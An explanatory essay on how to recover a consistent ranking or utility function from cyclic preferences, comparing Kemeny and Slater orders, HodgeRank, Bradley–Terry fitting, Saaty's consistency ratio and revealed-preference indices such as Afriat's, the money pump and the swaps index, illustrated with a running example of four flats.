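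The weighted problem can be hard even when the cycles come from very few consistent orderings. With only two, either one is a Kemeny order. Peters proves that the problem is NP-hard with three, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. (OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the first version of the proof, and Peters simplified it.) So even Mr Jones, who has only three characteristics to combine, could face a hard problem if his list of properties were long.

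Asking only which option comes first doesn't help. Lampis shows that deciding whether an option is on top in some Slater order belongs to a class of problems that researchers strongly suspect is larger than NP. Checking that a proposed ranking is a Kemeny order is also hard in general. According to *Consensus ranking by quantum annealing* (2025), this check is coNP-complete, so some correct rankings probably have no short proof.

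These results are about the worst cases among long lists. Ten flats have 3,628,800 orderings, and a computer can try them all. Twenty flats have about 2.4 × 10^18, so larger problems need better methods than trying every ordering.

A common approach is integer programming, which uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair to record which option comes first, adds constraints that forbid cycles, and minimises the total strength overturned. A graph can have exponentially many cycles, so *An Exact Method for the Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem* (Baharev, Schichl and colleagues, 2021) lists them only as needed. The method starts with a few known cycles and finds the set of arrows with the lowest total strength whose removal breaks them all. If a cycle remains in the graph, the method adds it to the list and solves the problem again. When no cycles remain, the answer is exact, because any set with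 lower total strength would leave at least one listed cycle unbroken. Baharev and colleagues designed the method for graphs with relatively few arrows.

Phung and Hamel first look for pairs that must appear in the same order in every nearest ranking. Suppose most voters prefer x to y, but a ranking puts y first with some candidates between them. Moving x up to just above y, or y down to just below x, would repair that comparison but might overturn others. If one of these moves must repair more than it overturns, whichever candidates are in between, then x comes before y in every nearest ranking. In the example with eight candidates, this test settles 24 of the 28 pairs, and the eight tied rankings differ only on the other four. Phung and Hamel report that combining such tests with integer programming solves problems with up to a thousand candidates.

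How long a problem takes to solve depends on more than its size. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, report that a plain feedback arc set program took more than 10,000 seconds on a graph with about 400 options and 4,000 arrows. They used a different solver, and their graphs contained many similar cycles that the program had to find one by one.

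Approximations can be used when exact methods are too slow. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) describes two older ones. Copeland's method ranks options by their number of pairwise wins. It can't separate flats A, B and C because each has two wins. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. The ranking that minimises the total of these sums across the input rankings is quick to find, and its total Kemeny distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

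That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the total includes disagreements that no ranking can avoid. For Mr Jones's rankings, the smallest total is 4, with 3 coming from those disagreements and 1 from overturned margins. A total of 8 would still meet the guarantee, but the overturned margins would then add up to 5.

### Does overturning less mean being more faithful?

The rule is easiest to justify if the person has a true ordering and makes random mistakes. Suppose each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and p is below one half. If an ordering requires r mistakes in N answers, the probability of those answers is

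p^r (1 − p)^(N − r),

which is highest when r is as small as possible. A Slater order is then the most likely true ordering if all orderings were equally likely beforehand. With an error rate of 10%, each of the three tied orderings of the flats is nine times as likely as one that overturns two preferences. Kemeny orders have a similar justification when several rankings are noisy copies of one correct ranking.

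Error rates are higher for closely matched options, so each overturned preference should have a weight of ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the error rate for that pair. This supports giving stronger preferences more weight, but not necessarily in proportion to their monetary value. An error rate of 1% gives a weight of 4.6 and one of 10% gives 2.2, so the first preference may deserve only about twice the weight of the second, even if it is worth nine times as much.

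Even if there is no true ordering to estimate, the nearest ordering could be a reasonable compromise, but only if the reversals are comparable. A reversal at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top, although someone renting a single flat cares mainly about which flat comes first. They may also have views about which of their preferences should be overturned, and the sums don't include those views.

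The answer also depends on which comparisons the person was asked to make. If nobody asks them to compare C with A, their answers contain no cycle and fit only the ordering ABCD. Leaving out the comparison between A and B instead gives BCAD, and leaving out the one between B and C gives CABD.

Adding options can change the result too. Suppose there are two identical flats of type B. Ranking A below B now overturns two preferences, and so does ranking B below C, while ranking C below A still overturns only one. Flat A now wins, where before there was a three-way tie. If C is the flat with a duplicate, B wins instead. Weighting preferences by strength makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. With ten identical flats of type C, ranking A first would overturn ten preferences worth 1 each, while ranking B first would overturn only the preference worth 9. Peters's proof uses the same effect, replacing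 single candidates with large groups of near-identical ones to make some comparisons count for more.

A single arrow may also be the wrong unit of change. People often state general preferences, such as preferring a garden to a balcony when everything else is equal. One such statement creates an arrow for every pair of flats that differ only in that way. Rauer and colleagues point out that removing the fewest arrows can leave a graph that matches no subset of the original statements. The graph might keep the preference for a garden among large flats but drop it among small ones, even though the person never made that distinction.

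They therefore remove whole statements, and compare dropping the fewest statements with dropping the statements that remove the fewest arrows. In one test, they combined the preferences of three simulated agents over nine features, which gave 468 statements and 4,024 arrows. Dropping the fewest statements removed 158 statements and 1,870 arrows, while minimising the arrows lost removed 256 statements and 1,720 arrows. For someone who meant the general statements, 98 more of them is a lot to give up to keep 150 comparisons they may never have thought about.

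## How is a utility function fitted to comparisons that contain cycles?

The ordering that overturns the fewest comparisons doesn't show how much better one option is than the next, and finding it can take a long time. An alternative is to find the utility function that comes closest to the person's answers, since none can match a cycle exactly, and then rank the options by their utilities.

### Splitting the strengths into utilities and a residual

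Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method of this kind, now known as HodgeRank. Write s(x,y) for the strength of the preference for x over y, with a minus sign if the person prefers y. HodgeRank chooses the utilities u that minimise

Σ (u(x) − u(y) − s(x,y))²,

where the sum covers every pair the person has compared. (Pairs can have different weights, for example if the person answered some questions more often than others.)

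When the person has compared all pairs and each counts equally, the solution is an average:

u(x) = (sum of x's strengths against the other options) / n.

Only differences between utilities matter, so this formula sets their average to zero.

| Flat | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Sum | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 9 | −1 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
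| B | −9 | | 2 | 4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −4 | | −12 | −3 |

When every voter ranks every candidate, the same calculation orders the candidates as the Borda count does, which gives each candidate points according to their place in each voter's ranking. HodgeRank extends the Borda count to data with missing comparisons.

Subtracting the differences in utility from the stated strengths leaves the residual.

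| Preference | Stated strength | Difference in utility | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| B over C | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| C over A | 1 | −2.25 | 3.25 |
| A over D | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| B over D | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| C over D | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

Each flat's residuals add up to zero. Flat A's, for instance, are 5.25 against B, −3.25 against C and −2 against D. Since no flat comes out ahead overall, the residuals consist entirely of preference strengths that form cycles.

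The squares of the stated strengths add up to 134. The squared differences in utility account for 76.5 of this, or 57%, and the squared residuals account for the remaining 57.5. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

### Why the fit overturns two preferences

The utilities rank the flats A, C, B, D. This ranking contradicts two comparisons, B over C and C over A, whereas the ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only C over A.

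The extra reversal comes from indirect evidence. To get the fitted difference between two options, count their direct comparison twice, add the route through each other option once, and divide by the number of options. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) works this out for three options, and the same pattern holds for more. For B and C, the direct comparison contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The route through A contributes −9 − 1 = −10, because B is 9 worse than A and A is 1 worse than C. The route through D contributes 4 − 4 = 0. The total is −6, and dividing by 4 puts B 1.5 below C.

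So B falls below C mainly because it loses to A by so much. If the person would pay only 2 to swap B for A, the fitted order would be A, B, C, D. Whether the 9 should have this much influence depends on what it measures. If it roughly measures how much better A is, it's good evidence that B is a poor flat, but if B only looks bad next to A, the 9 is irrelevant to choosing between B and C.

The influence of the 9 also depends on squaring the errors, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. Jiang and colleagues consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors instead, which is less sensitive to outliers. For the flats, this version gives A, B and C the same utility and puts D 4 below them. Any other utilities would have a larger total error. Around the cycle, the differences in utility cancel while the stated strengths add up to 12, so the errors on those three pairs must total at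 least 12. The three-way tie has a total error of exactly 12 and fits the comparisons with D perfectly.

Minimising squared errors therefore puts A clearly first, while minimising absolute errors ties it with B and C. In statistical theory, squared errors are the better choice when errors are normally distributed, and absolute errors are better when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, but six answers from one person are too few to tell which is the case.

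### HodgeRank as a repair rule

niplav tests HodgeRank on preferences without strengths by setting every strength to 1. For the flats, this also gives a three-way tie above D. A commenter on Jan Kirchner's post *inferring utility functions* (2022) compares the options to two rationality coaches. Faced with someone whose preferences among three ice creams form a cycle, one coach tells them to consider all three equally good, and the other tells them to switch one preference. The first coach avoids an arbitrary choice but gives up all three strict preferences.

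HodgeRank is much faster than searching for the nearest ordering. Its running time grows no faster than the cube of the number of options. Lim's survey *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) reports that a variant of the method ranked 17,770 films using about 100 million ratings from 480,189 Netflix viewers. HodgeRank also returns a single ordering, which may include ties.

HodgeRank does less well on niplav's other conditions. One is that a rule should leave a consistent ordering unchanged. HodgeRank does this when every strength is 1, since each option then has a higher sum than the one below it. niplav argues instead that the fitted differences reproduce the stated ones exactly, but that holds only if the strengths add up. Strengths of 1 do not, because if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2.

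It can fail when the strengths are unequal. Suppose the person in the running example changes their mind and now prefers A to C by 1. Their preferences no longer contain a cycle, and the ranking A, B, C, D agrees with all six comparisons. HodgeRank gives A 3.5, C 0.25, B −0.75 and D −3, so it still ranks C above B, even though the person prefers B to C and none of their other preferences conflict with that.

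Complete domination has a similar problem. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank preserves it when all strengths are 1, and has checked this on every graph with up to five options and on random graphs with up to 13. The proof is short if every pair is compared and there are no ties. If a group of *a* options dominates a group of *b* others, each option in the upper group beats all *b* and loses to at most *a* − 1, so its sum (wins minus losses) is at least *b* − *a* + 1. Each option in the lower group loses to all *a* and beats at most *b* − 1, so its sum is at most *b* − *a* − 1, which is 2 less than the lowest possible sum in the upper group.

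But if the person would pay only 1 rather than 4 to avoid flat D, the sums become 9 for A, 0 for C, −3 for D and −6 for B. Flat D now ranks above B, although the person prefers every other flat to D. The edit-distance rule never ranks such a flat above another, whether or not it takes the strengths of preferences into account.

niplav also found that HodgeRank can reverse consistent subsets of preferences, and on average preserves fewer of them than the edit-distance rule does.

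The ranking can also change when an option is removed. If someone else rents A, the utilities become 2 for B, 0.67 for C and −2.67 for D, so B moves above C. Klimenko proves that when options are ranked by their average strength against a reference group and the preferences contain a cycle, the order of at least two options depends on which others are in the group.

HodgeRank and the nearest ordering agree to a limited extent. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin showing that Kemeny's winner always ranks above Kemeny's loser in the Borda count, and that the Borda winner always ranks above the Borda loser under Kemeny's rule. Beyond that, the two orders can differ in any way.

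### Locating the inconsistency

Jiang and colleagues locate the inconsistency by adding up the strengths around each triangle of options. They call this sum the curl, after the measure of rotation in fluids. If the strengths came from utilities, every curl would be zero. The curl of A, B and C is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, the amount the broker collected for one lap of the money pump.

Among the other triangles, the curl is 9 for ABD, 2 for BCD and 1 for ACD. None of these triangles contains a cycle, but in each one the strength of the preference between the best and worst options differs from the sum of the other two strengths. The residual can therefore be large even when the ranking is consistent. For example, after the change of mind about A and C, no cycle is left, but the residual is still 35% of the squared strength.

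When someone hasn't compared every pair of options, checking triangles may miss a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, each by 1, and has never compared A with C or B with D. No three options have all been compared with each other, so there is no triangle to check, but the preferences still form a cycle and HodgeRank gives all four options the same utility. Jiang and colleagues call the part of the residual that comes from such cycles harmonic. It can't occur if the person has compared every pair.

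The distinction between local and harmonic inconsistency can show how far to trust a ranking. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a group of gourmets has no consistent preference among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then local, and the ranking is reliable for comparing foods that are far apart in it. Separating the local and harmonic parts takes more computation than finding the utilities, and the running time can grow with the ninth power of the number of options.

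Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films from the Netflix data. Two triangles had a large curl compared with the difference in utility between *Witness* and *October Sky*, so they concluded that the order of those two films should not be trusted. Other ways of averaging the ratings put them in different orders. By the same measure, the order of every pair among flats A, B and C is unreliable. But the order of B and D also counts as unreliable, although no cycle contradicts it, so the measure can cast doubt on a preference without good reason.

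They also report the residual's share of the squared strength, which was 0.43 for the flats. For the films, it was 0.30 when strength was the difference between the proportions of viewers preferring each film, 0.77 when it was the average difference in ratings, and 1.15 when it was based on ratios of ratings. The last figure can't be right as defined, because the residual is part of the total and its share can't exceed 1.

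### Fitting choices instead of strengths

Often we know only which option a person chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose someone chooses ten times between each pair of three flats, A, B and C. They choose A over B nine times, B over C six times and C over A six times. We can fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values for A, B and C that make these 30 choices most probable.

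When every pair appears equally often, the best values make each flat's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A won 13 times, C won 10 and B won 7, so the order is again A, C, B. The fitted values are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

| Choice | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |
| C over B | 40% | 60% |

The model gets the majority choice wrong for two of the three pairs, and its predictions are off by 20 percentage points on each. A standard test of the model's fit gives a p-value of about 0.02, though this is only approximate with ten choices per pair.

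We can also apply HodgeRank here by using the logarithm of the observed odds as the strength of each preference. This gives the same order, but the fitted probability that A is preferred to B is 77%. Maximum likelihood gives 70% because it puts less weight on the most lopsided odds, which are harder to estimate precisely.

Maximum likelihood gives every option a finite value only if the choices are somewhat inconsistent, meaning that they sometimes depart from a strict ordering. If the person also compared each flat with D and never chose D, lowering D's value would always make the choices more probable, so its best value would be minus infinity.

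Kirchner's post fits the same kind of model with a neural network. For each comparison, it adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(u(rejected) − u(chosen))),

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the actual choice. Developers also use this penalty to train reward models, which predict which outputs people will prefer. As mentioned earlier, the network recovered the correct order when about 10% of the choices were random. (If "random" means tossing a coin, only about 5% were wrong.) When Kirchner made some preferences cyclic, the network gave the options near the loop similar utilities.

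A commenter points out that a short list doesn't need a network, since one could store a value for each option. Kirchner agrees but says that a network can also estimate the value of options it wasn't trained on, using their similarity to others. This is useful when the options have known features, but it doesn't help decide how to treat a cycle.

Kirchner suggests that the similar utilities near the loop may be meaningful, because options that people confuse are probably close in value. This is plausible if the loop comes from errors. But someone who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A isn't confusing the options. The fit gives all three options equal utilities, and it gives the same utilities and choice probabilities for someone who tosses a coin each time, so only the residual distinguishes the two people.

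The commenter who thought a network unnecessary also notes that one can always find the best available approximation, however inconsistent the choices. Kirchner responds by comparing the fit with coin tossing. Always picking the flat with the higher fitted value would match 17 of the 30 choices in the example, while a coin would match 15 on average. In a likelihood test, the fitted model doesn't fit significantly better than coin tossing (p is about 0.3), even though the person chose A over B nine times out of ten.

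### Ratios and the 0.10 limit

In the 1970s, Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision-making method that asks people how many times better one option is than another. Suppose someone says that A is 4 times as good as B, B is 2 times as good as C, and A is 2 times as good as C. The first two answers imply that A is 8 times as good as C, so the ratios are inconsistent, although all three answers fit the ordering A, B, C.

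The answers go into a table with a row and a column for each option:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Saaty takes the options' weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. This is a list of positive numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table as a matrix. Here the weights are about 0.58 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.18 for C. With three options, least squares on the logarithms of the ratios gives the same weights, so Saaty's method is closely related to HodgeRank.

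The constant is the largest eigenvalue, λ. As *On Vargas's Proof of Consistency Test in AHP* explains, Saaty showed that λ is never less than the number of options, n, and the closer it is to n, the more consistent the ratios. For three options,

λ = 1 + t + 1/t,

where t is the cube root of the ratio implied by the indirect route divided by the ratio stated directly. Here t is the cube root of 8/2, or 1.59, so λ is about 3.22. The consistency index is

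(λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.22 / 2 = 0.11.

Saaty then divides this by 0.58, his figure for the average index of randomly filled tables with three options. The result, called the consistency ratio, is about 0.19 here. This is above the usual limit of 0.10, so an analyst would normally ask the person to reconsider their comparisons.

The limit is hard to justify. It allows answers to be up to a tenth as inconsistent as random ones, but comparing answers with random ones doesn't show why a tenth is acceptable and a fifth is not. The limit also doesn't separate cyclic preferences from consistent orderings. The person above fails despite having a consistent ordering. Someone who says that A is 1.2 times as good as B, B is 1.2 times as good as C, and C is 1.2 times as good as A has a cycle but passes with a ratio of 0.03.

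The usual answer scale, from 1 to 9, is another source of inconsistency. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* notes that it makes full consistency impossible even in quite simple cases. Suppose a person thinks A is 5 times as good as B, and B is 5 times as good as C. They should say that A is 25 times as good as C, but the most they can say is 9. Their consistency ratio is then 0.101, just over the limit, so they would have to change an accurate answer to pass, even though their underlying judgements are perfectly consistent.

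### Preferences as a field of arrows

Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020) consider options that vary continuously, such as combinations of wealth and security, rather than the separate items discussed so far. They represent preferences as a vector field. The arrow at each point shows which direction the agent would like to move in, and its length shows how strongly.

If the arrows come from a utility function, they all point uphill on it. If they rotate around a point, an agent that follows them could keep climbing and still return to where it started. The curl measures this rotation. With wealth w on one axis and security v on the other, and arrows with components P and Q, it is

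∂Q/∂w − ∂P/∂v.

A utility function requires the curl to be zero everywhere. For instance, arrows with components (v, w) come from the utility function wv, while arrows with components (−v, w) go round in circles and have a curl of 2. (If the agent's options leave a hole in the middle of the plane, a cycle can run around the hole even when the curl is zero at every available point. This corresponds to the harmonic part of HodgeRank's residual.)

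Aird proposes using Helmholtz's theorem to remove the curl. Under certain conditions, the theorem splits a vector field into a part without curl and a part that only circulates. The part without curl would give a consistent version of the preferences. A commenter expresses this as a least-squares problem of finding the utility function whose slopes come closest to the field's arrows. The solution is unique up to a constant if one also specifies what happens at the boundary of the region.

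The post doesn't apply the procedure to any data, and getting the arrows is difficult. Aird's example is Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. We know each car's weight and sportiness, and could draw a field of arrows that roughly fits these four preferences. But Aird acknowledges that many other fields would also fit, and would imply different preferences about other cars. The utility function therefore depends both on the repair and on a guess about preferences Alice never stated.

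Another commenter doubts that the curl should be removed. If the points are states of the world, someone might reasonably want to move in a circle or a spiral, like the person who enjoys travelling between three Californian cities. Circular preferences are inconsistent if the points are whole histories of the world, but then it is unclear what the arrows would mean.

### What a residual can mean

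All these methods can produce utilities from cyclic data, but they don't explain why the data are cyclic. The residual might come from mistakes. The flats give six comparisons for estimating three utility differences, which leaves three degrees of freedom, so a residual of 57.5 implies a typical error of √(57.5/3), or about 4.4. That is more than the person would pay for any swap except B for A, so if mistakes explain the residual, the person can barely judge these flats. Asking the same questions again would help to check this.

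A missing attribute could also cause a residual, but only if its effect changes from one comparison to another. If flat B is on a noisy street and the analyst doesn't know this, B's utility will be lower and no residual will appear. If the person thinks of the noise only when comparing B with A, it will affect that pair and not the others. In the Netflix data, the missing attribute was time. Average ratings of some films drifted up or down over the 74 months, so ratings from different dates weren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared only ratings that the same viewer gave in the same month.

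A person's preferences may also be truly cyclic, because they weigh several criteria or can't detect small differences. Jiang and colleagues accept this possibility and say that when the cyclic part is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle. Klimenko goes further and denies that such preferences are irrational. He uses the same averages as HodgeRank to choose from a particular set of options, but doesn't claim that the options have any value apart from that set.

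A small residual doesn't show that the agent has a utility function either. Three comparisons that link all four flats without forming a loop will always fit perfectly, whatever the answers, because inconsistency requires a loop. Adding easy comparisons can also make the residual relatively small while a cycle remains. Suppose we add a derelict flat, and the person would pay 100 to have any of the other four instead. The utilities now account for 99.8% of the squared strength, up from 57%, but the person still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

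Even a perfect fit on many comparisons may not come from preferences. Jiang and colleagues applied HodgeRank to the exchange rates among seven currencies, using the logarithm of each rate as the strength of the comparison, and found no residual beyond rounding error. A currency market has no preferences, and its rates are consistent because traders profit from any inconsistency until it disappears, or perhaps in this case because the website that published the rates calculated some from others. A person's answers could be equally consistent because they looked up a published ranking, and a language model's could be because it learned one from its training data.

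## How is a preference ordering recovered from inconsistent choices?

The repairs described so far start from a person's answers about pairs of options. Economists more often have a record of what someone chose from a menu or bought at given prices. Each choice reveals several preferences. For example, a person who chooses flat B from a list of four reveals a preference for B over A, C and D. When such choices conflict, an analyst who wants an ordering has to decide which to discount, and economists have several ways of doing this.

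### Shoppers and budgets

Suppose a shopper buys basket x₁ at prices p₁ and basket x₂ at prices p₂. Write p₁·x₂ for what basket x₂ would have cost at the first prices. By buying x₁, the shopper directly reveals that it is at least as good as x₂ if

p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂,

meaning that x₂ was affordable. If x₂ would have cost less, the shopper reveals a strict preference for x₁, because they turned down x₂ and some change.

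The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles among these preferences if any preference in the cycle is strict. If a chain of purchases reveals that x₁ is at least as good as x₂, x₂ at least as good as x₃, and so on to xₙ, the shopper must not directly reveal a strict preference for xₙ over x₁. This is Suzumura's condition applied to purchases.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) states the theorem, a set of purchases fits a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. In symbols, the purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are utilities uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every two purchases s and t,

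uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here λₜ is how much the shopper values a little more money at purchase t. Once we have these numbers, we can give any basket x the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all purchases t, and this utility function explains every purchase. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), Diewert showed in 1973 that a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can check a condition equivalent to GARP.

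*Testing for Rationality* (Dean, 2015) gives an example with two shoppers, here called Nora and Paul, who each spend 10 a week on apples and pears. In week 1 both fruits cost 2. In week 2 apples cost 3 and pears cost 1.

| Basket | Buyer | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 4 pears | Nora, week 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 apples, 3 pears | Paul, week 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 apples, 1 pear | Both, week 2 | 8 | 10 |

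In week 1 Nora chose four pears and one apple when she could have had the three-apple basket for 8, so she reveals a strict preference for the four-pear basket. In week 2 she chose the three-apple basket when she could have had the four-pear basket for 7, so she reveals the opposite preference. Afriat's inequalities would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 3λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive. Paul also violates GARP, but by less.

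### Four measures of inconsistency

A set of choices either passes or fails GARP, and one careless purchase is enough to make it fail. Economists therefore measure how far choices are from passing. The table applies four of these measures to Nora's and Paul's choices.

| Measure | What it removes | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | The same share of every budget | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Varian's index | A separate share of each budget | 0.80 and 1 | 1 and 0.90 |
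| Houtman–Maks index | Whole purchases | Keeps 1 of 2 | Keeps 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | Nothing | 25% | 15% |

To compute Afriat's index, we multiply every budget by the same number e, between 0 and 1, and count a rejected basket as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the highest e below which no cycle remains. Cutting Nora's budgets by just over 20% makes the three-apple basket unaffordable in week 1 but leaves the four-pear basket affordable in week 2, so the repair ranks the three-apple basket higher. Cutting Paul's budgets by just over 10% removes the preference from week 2 and leaves the one from week 1, so the repair ranks the three-apple basket lower.

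*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* calls this by far the most widely used index of its kind. The 2024 paper interprets it as a measure of waste. Nora's purchases fit a utility function if we allow that she may have wasted up to 20% of her money. Her tastes might instead have changed between the two weeks. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* points out that the waste interpretation needs only observable data, whereas a change in preferences can't be observed. This makes waste easier to measure, but doesn't show that Nora wasted any money.

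Shrinking every budget can also delete preferences that play no part in a cycle. Varian's index avoids some of this by allowing a different cut for each purchase and choosing the cuts that are smallest overall. For Nora, that means cutting only the week 1 budget. With more purchases, the choice of cuts depends on how they are added up.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP on its own. It doesn't require prices, so it also works for choices from menus. But it gives Nora and Paul the same score, because for each of them, dropping either purchase removes the cycle.

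The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Someone who bought Nora's four-pear basket at week 2 prices and her three-apple basket at week 1 prices could sell each to her in the week she chose it. The profit would be (10 − 7) + (10 − 8) = 5, or 25% of the 20 she spends. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

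Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the purchase after the last is the first. If a shopper has several cycles, Echenique and colleagues summarise them by the mean or median of their indices.

Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. If we treat the sums in the running example as savings given up, ignoring a preference worth 1 breaks the cycle, but going around it once costs 12. Echenique and colleagues construct an extreme case of this difference. In one version, a shopper spends 0.10, 0.10 and 1 on three baskets. The first two purchases reveal only weak preferences, because the next basket in the cycle would have cost exactly the same. In the third, the shopper pays 1 when the first basket would have cost 0.01. The money pump index is 0.99/1.20, or 82.5%. Yet any cut in the budgets, however small, removes the two weak preferences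 and breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper.

Afriat's index also doesn't reflect the number of violations. Dean notes that adding violations no worse than the worst one leaves it unchanged, while a single severely inconsistent choice can bring it close to zero. The money pump index is calculated from every cycle, but it only measures inconsistency and doesn't produce an ordering.

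### The swaps index

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes a measure that returns an ordering and accounts for how bad each choice was. For each choice, the measure counts the options on the menu that a candidate ordering ranks above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one to make the choice optimal.

Let f(M,a) be the share of all observations in which the person faces menu M and chooses a. The swaps index is

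min over orderings P of Σ f(M,a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a).

The ordering that achieves this minimum is the swaps ordering. If every menu has only two options, it overturns the fewest choices, so the flats give the same three-way tie as before. Suppose the person also chooses once from all four flats and takes B.

| Ordering | Swaps in the six pairs | Swaps in the full menu | Total |
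|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A, D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B, D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The extra choice breaks the tie in favour of B, C, A, D. With seven equally weighted observations, the index is 1/7.

Apesteguia and Ballester first illustrate the index with someone who has chosen consistently from every menu drawn from k options, ranked from 1 (best) to k (worst), and then makes a rare mistake. The mistake is choosing option x from the full menu, and it makes up a small share α of the data. If α is small enough, the swaps ordering still ranks the options from 1 to k, and the index is α(x − 1). The index is therefore α if the person chooses the second-best option and α(k − 1) if they choose the worst. The Houtman–Maks measure of inconsistency, the share of observations to discard, is α in both cases.

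Four flats, for instance, can form 11 menus of two or more. Suppose someone who ranks them A, B, C, D chooses correctly ten times from each menu, then makes one mistake with the full menu. Taking B adds one swap and taking D adds three, but Houtman–Maks drops one observation in either case. No other ordering fits the choices better than A, B, C, D, because each would contradict at least the ten correct choices from one pair.

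Afriat's and Varian's indices depend on prices, so a worse mistake doesn't always count as a larger inconsistency. If the best option is also the cheapest, Varian's index requires cutting the budget until that option is unaffordable, whichever mistake the person made. Under Afriat's index, choosing the worst option can even count as the smaller inconsistency.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that seven conditions together determine the swaps index up to its unit of measurement. The condition that separates it from Houtman–Maks requires that, if two menus share only option a, mistakenly choosing a from the combined menu counts as much as mistakenly choosing it once from each menu. Houtman–Maks takes the larger of the two mistakes instead of adding them.

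Adding swaps this way treats them all as equally serious. Taking B from a menu with ten identical flats of type A counts as ten swaps, although the person is no worse off than if the menu had only one flat of type A. Apesteguia and Ballester also describe a version that weights each pair of options separately, for analysts who know how different the options are, but the choices alone don't provide those weights.

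Finding the swaps ordering is the same problem as finding the nearest ordering with weighted comparisons. Each time the person chooses a from a menu, we record a preference for a over every other option on the menu. We then look for the ordering that contradicts the fewest of these preferences, counting repeats. The same integer programs apply, and large problems can be just as hard.

### When the swaps ordering is the true one

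Suppose a person has a true ordering and sometimes chooses against it. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers this ordering if the choices satisfy a condition they call P-monotonicity. The condition requires that if x is truly better than y, the person chooses x at least as often as y across all the menus that contain both. The person must choose x more often than y if the data include the menu with only x and y.

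The proof compares the true ordering with any other. The other ordering must place some option y directly above an option x that the true ordering ranks higher. Exchanging x and y affects only menus that contain both. It removes one swap each time the person chose x from such a menu and adds one each time they chose y. Since they chose x at least as often, the total number of swaps can't rise. Repeating this step eventually produces the true ordering, which therefore has the smallest total. If every menu appears in the data, no other ordering has a total that small.

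Several models of error satisfy the condition:

- Independent noise, where the size of the errors may vary from menu to menu.
- Trembles, where the person usually takes the best option but sometimes overlooks it and picks another at random.
- Costly control, where the person accepts some mistakes because avoiding them takes effort.

The indices based on money can fail even with only two flats. Suppose someone chooses the better flat 99 times out of 100, but the worse flat is more expensive. Afriat's index ignores how often each choice occurs, and making the expensive flat unaffordable takes a smaller budget cut than making the cheaper one unaffordable. The ranking that fits best by this index therefore puts the worse flat first, even though the person chose it only once.

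Apesteguia and Ballester say that Houtman–Maks can also fail. In their example, a person picks the worse of two options more often when only those two are available, but picks the better one often enough on larger menus to compensate. In each of the three models above, the person chooses the best option on any menu more often than any other, so keeping as many observations as possible also recovers the true ordering. The swaps index does better only when errors favour the wrong option on some menus and balance out across others.

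The swaps ordering can be wrong when people repeatedly overlook good options. If flat A is the best but appears far down a website, someone might notice it only 30% of the time, take it whenever they do, and otherwise take B. The swaps ordering then puts B first. The theorem also applies to exact choice probabilities, which a small sample may not reflect. If a person picks the better of two flats 60% of the time, the worse one will still be chosen more often in about 15% of records of 25 choices.

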